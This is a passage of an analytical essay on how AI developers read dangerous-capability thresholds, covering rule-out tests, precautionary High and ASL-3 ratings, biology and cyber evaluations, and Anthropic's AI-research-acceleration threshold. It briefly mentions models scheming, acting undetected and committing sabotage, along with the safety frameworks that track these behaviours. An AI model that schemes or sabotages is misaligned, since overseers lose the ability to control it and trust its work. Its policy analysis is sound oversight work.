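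Developers can avoid such disputes by publishing both lines. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced, includes an "early warning threshold" and a "hazardous capability indicator" for each danger. If a model scores below the first, the developer is confident that it lacks the dangerous ability. The second is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. For Heron, the two figures would be 55 and 70, so a score of 58 would clearly be a warning. The template also requires a written argument, approved by an outside party, that the next round of training will not cross a dangerous threshold before the safeguards are ready.

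### Why a forecast did not trip the wire

The forum exchange also covered how an early warning differs from a forecast. Anthropic's teams had estimated that with three more months of elicitation and no further pretraining, Claude 3 had about a 30% chance of passing the autonomy yellow line. They also estimated about a 30% chance of it passing at least one of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lines, and 5% for cybersecurity. A reader asked how high the estimate would have to be before Anthropic treated a line as already crossed.

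In the comments on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the employee answered that it was reasonable to continue at basically any probability because the yellow line was already a buffer. Pausing before a model reached it would disrupt work without improving safety much. Anthropic could use a high estimate to decide where it needed harder tests or more research on elicitation. Tying a pause to the estimate would also risk "some pretty nasty epistemic distortions", because the people making the estimate would have a reason to settle on 35% if 40% would stop everyone's work.

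This is a good argument if the buffer is large enough to cover the gains the teams are forecasting. It is weaker if nobody knows how large the buffer is, as Anthropic admitted for one domain five months later. The early-warning reading also still needs forecasts, because the developer needed one to choose 55 as the threshold, even if it can tell without one that Heron's 58 is above it.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

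Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", each with a separate "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. If the company tests less often, it has to lower the alert threshold to get the same protection. If its models improve faster, it can either lower the threshold or test more often. Staff test the model with scaffolding and other aids so that the evaluations also cover the products people are likely to build with it.

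An alert leads to a response plan. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind expected most plans to rely on security to keep people from stealing the weights and on measures against misuse, such as filters and further safety training. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described a broader assessment that builds on the early-warning tests and includes an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

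The latest version of the Frontier Safety Framework listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page is 3.1, from April 17, 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomed the new Tracked Capability Levels but found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms. The model was better at cybersecurity tasks than its predecessor, and Google kept its protections active. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, a tripped test would have stopped training unless the next level's security was ready.

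Because Google's response to an alert can be mild, a false alarm does little harm, and the company can set the threshold low. A mild response also gives less protection. The alert is useful mainly if engineers use the extra time to prepare for the critical level, and outsiders cannot easily see whether they do. A headline saying that Gemini had "reached a cybersecurity threshold" would be accurate but misleading if it didn't say which threshold.

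### Precursor capabilities

A developer can also watch for the skills that a dangerous ability depends on. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025), a proposal from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls these "precursory capabilities". A model could not do the dangerous thing without them. For example, a model may need to be able to troubleshoot failed experiments before it can guide a novice. Pistillo proposes that companies break each dangerous ability into such components, order them from most basic to most advanced, and use them as "penultimate redlines" that trigger safeguards.

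The proposal's main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Google DeepMind has since adopted something similar. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act without detection and its knowledge of its own circumstances. Anthropic's checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours had a similar role in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. To rule out the higher threshold for automated AI research, the company considered it enough to show that a model fell short of the checkpoint.

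Testers can measure a single skill more easily than "meaningful" help to a novice. If companies agreed on a common list, outsiders could also compare their models. As with OpenAI's rule-out tests, however, a pass proves much less than a failure, and it does not show how long the remaining obstacles will last. A model might gain the last three skills over two years, or all in a single training run. Testers may also be wrong that a skill is necessary, since a model that lacks it might get the same result with a tool or human help.

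Pistillo considers the objection that experts understand AI abilities too poorly to agree on a list of them, and that standards take too long to develop. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow a thousandfold in those three years. Pistillo answers that companies could start with the abilities they already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and leave formal standards for later. That seems feasible, but a partial list would be a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe, because the abilities experts disagree about may be the ones that matter.

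### Is a margin arbitrary if nobody can size it?

Critics of the early-warning reading can fairly ask why Heron's threshold should be 55 when the developer cannot show that 45 or 65 would be worse. If the number is a guess, calling it a safety margin makes it sound more scientific than it is. A company can also change the threshold when it becomes inconvenient, and nobody will be able to prove the new number wrong.

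But a developer that refuses to guess a margin has in effect set it at zero, which would be right only if it tested its models continuously and could install safeguards immediately. The developer's testing schedule also limits how small the margin can reasonably be. If it tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a threefold buffer is too small, because a model could go from just below the threshold to past the danger point between two tests. Anthropic could therefore rule out a threefold buffer, even though it could not show that six was the right number.

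Developers can also adjust the margin as they learn, though their experience will be biased. When a threshold trips too early, everyone soon sees that it has delayed work on a harmless model, but when one trips too late, the company may not find out until someone has misused the model. A company that corrects only the errors it notices will therefore tend to reduce its margins over time. Anthropic reduced its margin when it downgraded the autonomy threshold. That decision may well have been justified, but the company would not have had comparable evidence that a threshold was too high.

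The objection is strongest when crossing the line triggers a very disruptive response. Halting a training run for months over a guess is hard to defend. An extra round of tests, an earlier start on security work or a temporary limit on further training is much easier to defend, because it causes little disruption if the guess is wrong. A developer can therefore set a low line for these lighter precautions and keep the most disruptive ones for a line closer to the danger, where it has better evidence.

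## The view that a rating means danger cannot be ruled out

A developer's evidence can be inconclusive even when a model is close to the danger mark. With the best current methods, Heron would score between 61 and 73, and the danger mark is 70, so nobody can show whether it has the ability. The present-ability and rule-out readings both concern what Heron can do today, but they assign the burden of proof differently. On the rule-out reading, safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability.

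Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI has reasoned similarly about biology since July 2025 and about cybersecurity since February 2026.

### Why inability is hard to prove

One convincing success shows that a model can do something, but failures prove much less. Suppose Heron fails all 20 independent tries at a laboratory design task. Testers can then be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 14%. At a 14% success rate, an attacker who made another 20 tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 1%, and that limit would apply only to the prompts and tools they had used.

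One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. A developer that protects a harmless model wastes money and inconveniences some legitimate users. If it fails to protect a dangerous one, people may die. Let C be the cost of the safeguards and L the expected loss they would prevent if the model does have the ability. The safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability that it does is greater than C/L. If L is 50 times C, they are worthwhile at any probability above 2%. A developer that waited for proof might not act until the probability was 90% or 95%, long after the safeguards had become worthwhile. But "cannot rule out" fits a probability of 3% as well as one of 60%, so a reader can't tell from those words alone how likely the developer thinks the danger is.

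In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability. To pass a rule-in test, a model must consistently succeed at tasks that would themselves be a cause for concern. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually involve a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. If safeguards had required a positive finding, most of these developers would have been waiting for the result of a trial they had not reported running.

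### Why Anthropic could not clear Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only baseline protections, but it had improved on some of the stand-in tests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to release its next top model under the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed, and it expected to have to improve them through use.

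The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. It concentrated on biology, where it set these bars and got these results:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
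|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: plan to acquire a bioweapon | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
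| DNA designs that work and evade screening | Success with at least one pathogen | None | None |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |

In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

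The result for Opus 4 was within the limit that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". That was sensible with such small groups. If the control group had averaged 22% and the Opus 4 group had still averaged 63%, the ratio would have been 2.86, over the limit. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points either way on both averages.

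Another limit of the trial is that it could help to clear a model but could hardly have shown that one was over the threshold. The control score was 25%, so a fivefold improvement would have required an impossible 125%. Anthropic also gave an alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required 105%, which is also impossible.

The virology tasks raised Anthropic's concern further. Opus 4 had five attempts to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. It scored above the rule-in bar on one task and between the two bars on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the model over three days, reported "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. But Deloitte found that Opus 4 made critical errors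 that would have stopped many attackers. On the weapons knowledge questions, the model did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections. It did not find that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model's abilities required the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It added that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard without being sure the standard was needed.

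Sonnet 4 shows how much judgment went into ruling a model out. It scored above 50% on both virology tasks. Anthropic would have ruled the ability out below that level, so the model needed further evaluation. Anthropic cleared it based on other evidence, including its much smaller uplift and Deloitte's finding that it was similar to Sonnet 3.7. The uplift trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, but Anthropic did not expect this to change the decision. If Anthropic had required every test to rule out the ability, Sonnet 4 would have needed ASL-3 protections as well.

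### How Anthropic ruled out the next level

Under its policy, Anthropic could release Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections only if it determined that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. In biology, Anthropic associated ASL-4 with substantial help to state weapons programs with moderate resources, for example in designing new weapons. Anthropic called its work on this threat preliminary but was confident that Opus 4 was far below the threshold.

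It had three main pieces of evidence. All the Claude models it tested scored clearly below the rule-out bar on four of six computational biology tasks. On one of the other two, half the answers from the new models scored above the lower bar. Some high scores came from models finding or remembering published results, which did not test whether they could analyze a new pathogen.

The second piece of evidence came from SecureBio's questions on creative ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 0.10, and nobody knew what score would indicate danger, so Anthropic treated the small gain as weak evidence. Opus 4 would have scored 0.81 if Anthropic had counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30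 answers was right. This is a fair limit on the argument from repeated attempts, because extra tries help an attacker much less with a biological design than with a computer break-in, where success is obvious.

Finally, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing whether the model could help specialists develop new threats. The expert found that it gave some help in at least one place but was no better overall than Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged to be far below ASL-4.

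Much of this case therefore depends on similarity to an older model. That is reasonable for one comparison, but a developer that clears each model because it resembles the last can miss a large change made up of small ones. Anthropic called this danger a "frog-boiling effect" when discussing the creative biology questions, and for that reason refused to treat them as strong evidence. Two months later, OpenAI cited the same danger as a reason to rate a model High.

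### OpenAI's biology ratings

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) forecast that "upcoming AI models" would reach High, while the company's existing models, including o3, were still below it. OpenAI conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make weapons, but it did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company was worried that people without a background in biology would be able to do dangerous things, and was not necessarily predicting new kinds of bioweapons.

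A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, writing that it lacked "definitive evidence" but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), also said the company could not be sure, but thought releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of the card, observed that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's answer was that o3 and its other recent models had already been "on the cusp" of High, so a small gain could be enough to reach it. A test run by SecureBio also gave some evidence of a real advance. On ten very difficult questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought the ability to combine many sources would be particularly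 useful to an attacker.

Three weeks later, OpenAI gave a different reason for treating GPT-5 as High. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reported no definitive evidence and described the model as still "on the cusp" of the ability. SecureBio had found it broadly similar to o3. OpenAI was treating it as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might make it more capable. This is closer to the forecast reading, because the safeguards were mainly for what a later version might do. A reader who saw only the rating would have assumed that OpenAI's reason was the same as for ChatGPT agent.

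### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI made a much clearer rule-out argument in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced ways to break into systems, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat attacks or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes high scores on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

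A model that fell short on any one test was therefore unlikely to be High. OpenAI had cleared earlier models with the help of such failures. It described the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, as "very capable" in cybersecurity but found that it lacked the consistency needed for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three:

- On professional hacking puzzles, which test the discovery of weaknesses, it matched GPT-5.2-Codex.
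- On a benchmark of flaws in web applications, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, it scored 90%, up from 87%.
- In simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight.

Passing did not prove the model was High, because a model could pass all three tests and still fail in an attack on a real company. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders to interrupt an attack. The security firm Irregular also tested the model on separate multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none. OpenAI said it was not sure the model had the abilities that define High, but because the model had met all three warning levels, the company could not "rule out the possibility that it is in fact Cyber High" and applied the safeguards.

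An outsider can follow this reasoning and say what would have changed the decision, because failing any one test would have counted strongly against the rating. In biology, by contrast, OpenAI's models still scored below the expert median of 42% on the laboratory protocol test in February 2026, and the company continued to treat them as High. It had never said a model must pass that test to be dangerous, so the decision was consistent with its rules. But readers can't tell which biology results, if any, would have been low enough for OpenAI not to treat a model as High.

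### Whether OpenAI has confirmed or withdrawn the ratings

A year later, OpenAI had still not settled the question in biology. In July 2026, it was still "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. By then it had extended the cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It had then applied both ratings to its fast everyday models, starting with the one in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*.

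The nearest thing to a confirmation in biology came in June 2026 with a specialist model for life sciences. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) that its biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". Later in the card, it wrote that it was "treating this launch as High", as it had with the general model from which it made this one. That wording suggests a precaution, although the introduction reads like a finding. Perhaps the scores had crossed the levels that OpenAI set for its tests, but the committee had still not decided whether the model could give a novice meaningful help.

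In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding with Astra in 2026, but at the Critical level. That finding does not help determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High in February. Anthropic may also have left open whether Claude Opus 4 met the threshold for ASL-3. It still described the ASL-3 decision as precautionary in a later account of its work on biological risk.

Developers have little reason to settle these questions once a model has the safeguards. A positive finding would not change what the company has to do, and a better model will soon replace the current one. A negative finding could let the company drop the safeguards, but it would have to pay for an uplift trial and then defend the decision in public. The precaution can therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

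### Whether the rating is a finding or a precaution

Critics of the rule-out reading can point out that people easily mistake these ratings for discoveries. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only his post would have thought that OpenAI had observed the ability, although the company was saying at the time that it had no definitive evidence. Fortune (2026) quoted both statements but explained the rating as OpenAI's belief that the model was good enough at coding and reasoning to meaningfully enable real harm.

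The confusion matters to anyone who uses ratings as evidence about AI progress. OpenAI's evidence supports only the claim that, from July 2025, the company was no longer willing to act as if novices couldn't get meaningful help with a bioweapon. A policymaker who counts models rated High might instead conclude that novices could get such help from that date onward.

Developers can reply that they disclosed this uncertainty. OpenAI stated in the system cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex that it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic made the same point prominently when it announced ASL-3. Some outsiders reported it correctly. *Risky Business*, an article by the biosecurity organization NTI, called the ChatGPT agent rating a "significant step" and explained that OpenAI was acting on a risk as a precaution. The reply is a good one for people who read the system cards, but it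 is weaker for those who see only a headline or a row in a comparison table, where "High" looks the same whether the developer found the ability or could not rule it out. Developers could avoid this confusion by publishing two entries for each model, one for what they found and another for the safeguards they are applying.

### Saturated tests

The rating also becomes less informative as models improve. A test is saturated when nearly every new model passes it, so the results no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic called the virology questions with images saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human experts. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI, found the same pattern in most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. AI systems mostly scored below expert level on these tests in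 early 2023 but soon clearly exceeded it. Epoch AI also asked whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision to activate ASL-3.

The problem extends beyond biology to Anthropic's autonomy thresholds. Anthropic used a programming task from METR in which the model removes near-duplicate lines from a file. If at least 20% of a model's attempts succeeded, Anthropic could not use the task to rule out the ability to do software work that takes a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and Sonnet 4 in eight of 29 (28%), and Anthropic retired the task as a rule-out test. It later had similar trouble ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

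Once a developer's tests can no longer rule out danger, the developer cannot clear any new model, including small and cheap ones. The ratings for GPT-5.5 Instant and Luna may be correct, since a fast model in 2026 can be more capable than the best model of 2025. But a developer with such tests would have given them the same ratings even if they were harmless. OpenAI also counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals cannot hide the model's capabilities. This is prudent, but it makes a model that refuses often look more capable than it is.

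Developers answer that they keep writing harder tests. OpenAI had two simulated network attacks in July 2025, five in August and 15 by the following February. It also switched to a harder version of the virology questions, in which a model has to select every correct answer and no wrong ones. That lowered the human baseline from 40% to 22.1%, but all the models OpenAI tested beat the new baseline too. Tests can also still rule out a High rating in some areas. OpenAI could not rule out High for cybersecurity, but in the same card it ruled out High for AI self-improvement.

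A rule-out test works only if a dangerous model would be sure to pass it, so it has to be easier than the dangerous task itself. If it is harder, a model could fail it and still be able to help a novice make a weapon. Once a model passes every such test, another one can't settle whether it is dangerous. The developer then needs rule-in evidence, such as an uplift trial in a real laboratory with a harmless organism. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was investing in studies of this kind.

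A developer can also move its rule-out tests up to the next threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" first among its biology results, ahead of "additional" tests for ASL-3. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 two design problems that require far more skill than helping a novice does. In one, the model had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to particular proteins, and OpenAI set the level of concern at beating a freely available program 80% of the time. The model fell well short. That result helps to distinguish it from a more dangerous model, which the High rating alone can no longer do.

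## The view that a threshold can be met on a forecast: Anthropic's AI research threshold

Even a precautionary rating concerns an existing model, but on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its thresholds because of what it expected from future models. It had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before and had judged in the system card that this model did not meet that threshold.

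The threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries that faster research would bring other dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare. Its November decision is the clearest case so far of the view that a developer can treat a threshold as met because it expects the ability soon.

### From one junior researcher to a whole company's pace

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower one, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. It reached the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining what the company had done about them.

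Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, was a full rewrite of the policy. The threshold now required AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which was roughly equivalent to the old higher level. Anthropic had estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year during that period, so two years of growth come to about 1,200-fold, close to the 1,000-fold in a year that version 2 had treated as dramatic.

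Some readers pointed out that the new phrase could refer either to a doubling of overall progress in AI abilities or to a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2.

Anthropic revised the threshold again before the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which lists the update among recent policy changes. The wording that applied that autumn is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8. The company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is substitution, which means that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, "within a factor of 5". The other is dramatic acceleration, which has several conditions:

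- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research.
- The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

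"Double the rate" means two years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this is a much higher bar than doubling productivity. Suppose that computing power still grows threefold in Anthropic's example. Better algorithms then have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labor, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labor. Cotra, who works at METR but gave a personal view, put the increase needed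 at about four to nine times, then raised the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic staff informally reported that internal models were speeding up their work about 12-fold. The reported speedup would have easily passed a threshold for productivity, but it put Anthropic close to the threshold as the company interpreted it.

### Models that tests could no longer clear

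By the time of the February rewrite, Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out AI R&D-4, the lower of the 2025 levels. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold. But it added, as it had in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It described the assessments required as "more subjective than we would like".

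When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic was therefore already producing an argument much like the affirmative case, although it had not found that any model had crossed the threshold that required one.

The February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an employee at job level L4 within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding or tools. A "no" was therefore partly a forecast. An employee who thought the model would need two months of work on its tools before it could do the job should have answered "yes".

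METR (2026) did not think the survey was good evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR had also found in its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A small sample is a particular problem when the important answer is rare. If one in ten well-informed employees would have said "yes", a survey of 15 of them would contain no "yes" about 21% of the time.

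METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced anyone, and that asking about replacement would not reveal this. It recommended that Anthropic report other evidence, including more leading indicators, which change before the outcome does. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, such as METR's own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the risk report.

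Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold two weeks after admitting that AI R&D-4 was hard to rule out. It looks as if Anthropic raised the threshold so that its models would not meet it. In Anthropic's defense, its current policy has a separate threshold for models that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, and it recommends that developers of such models argue that the models will not do so. Anthropic treated that threshold as applying to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, according to *Overview*, a third-party summary of that model's system card. Anthropic therefore kept much of the work that AI R&D-4 would have required, but it no longer has a threshold for when a model can do a junior researcher's job.

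With Mythos Preview, the main question became what was causing the faster progress. An index that combines many benchmark scores showed that abilities had begun to improve 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where in the data analysts placed the change. Most of that range is above two. Anthropic attributed the speedup to advances by human researchers and so concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

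That may have been right, but a measured doubling settles little on its own. Someone also has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, and that can't be measured because the year can't be rerun.

Anthropic also cleared several later models, mainly by comparing them with people or with earlier models. It found Claude Opus 5 about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for its research staff. On September 1, it judged Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers and thought the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. Neither comparison would reveal much if the trend was approaching a doubling of that pace.

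### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered its models up to July 15, including unreleased ones. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

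In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares Anthropic's statements on the threshold and gives more of the company's reasoning. Anthropic's leading indicators suggested that AI was speeding up progress "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that other factors had caused the faster pace in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping that pace up.

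METR studied the unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR evidently regarded the threshold as an early warning, so it could consider the risk low even if Anthropic had crossed it.

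Zinner reports that METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a speedup of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would then grow about 76-fold in a year, while a doubling requires 81-fold growth. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15.

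METR published a wider study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central estimate was that abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

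The range is so wide that the threshold could be far off or already far exceeded. If growth is ninefold in a normal year, it would be about 17-fold in a year at 1.3 times the usual rate and 729-fold at three times the rate. The result also depends on which models the analysts include. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with access only to the released models would therefore have found a smaller acceleration.

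Cotra had not seen the study unredacted, but concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was a claim about the present, and Anthropic's announcement four days later was more limited.

### The prospectus and the system card

The announcement came in a prospectus, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed the first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Zinner traces how the company changed one passage over the next two weeks. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

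On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations of future models, and contrasted that basis with what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It was still assessing the underlying data.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, published the day before, Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all its researchers and that the company did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card included the views of METR, which had tested an early version of the model by September 23. METR (2026) found the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but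 it was also uncertain.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it covers | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Models up to July 15 | No, but with less confidence than before |
| November 2 | First amended prospectus | Anthropic as a company | Perhaps "imminently" |
| November 5 | METR's review | Models up to July 15 | Plausibly |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | Mythos 5.2 | No, but uncertain |
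| November 10 | Second amended prospectus | Expected models and overall pace | Yes |

### How both November statements can be true

The last two rows do not contradict each other, because Anthropic can meet the threshold without having any model that meets it. Suppose Heron's developer scores each new model on an index of general ability. Before AI helped much with research, the index never rose by more than 10 points a year for long, so a doubling means a rise of 20 points in a year. Last year it rose by 18 points. Early results from models in training suggest that it will rise by 23 points next year, mostly because AI is doing more of the research. The developer has not observed a doubling but expects one, so under a rule that accepts either, the company has met the threshold even though Heron has not.

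A judgment about one model is harder to interpret when the threshold concerns the pace of progress. A single model either can or can't replace the research staff, but the pace depends on every model the company uses, along with its people and computers. Mythos 5.2 might add little by itself and still belong to a series of models that together double the pace. The card's "no" is therefore easiest to understand as a judgment about whether Mythos 5.2 can replace the research staff, or about the evidence from models up to and including Mythos 5.2.

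Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, nevertheless objected to the finding. He called Anthropic's position gaslighting, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier of a speedup of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. That accusation is too strong, because 1.9 is below two and METR was very uncertain. But the uncertainty is also a problem for Anthropic. In 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not show that the model was below the weapons threshold. Under the same rule, an uncertain finding that Mythos 5.2 was below the AI research threshold would have been treated as meeting it. For AI research, Anthropic seems to have required positive evidence about existing models while accepting an expectation about future ones.

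### What the determination set in motion

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing if it could not provide the protections a threshold required. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

For AI research, the company's own plan includes:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers
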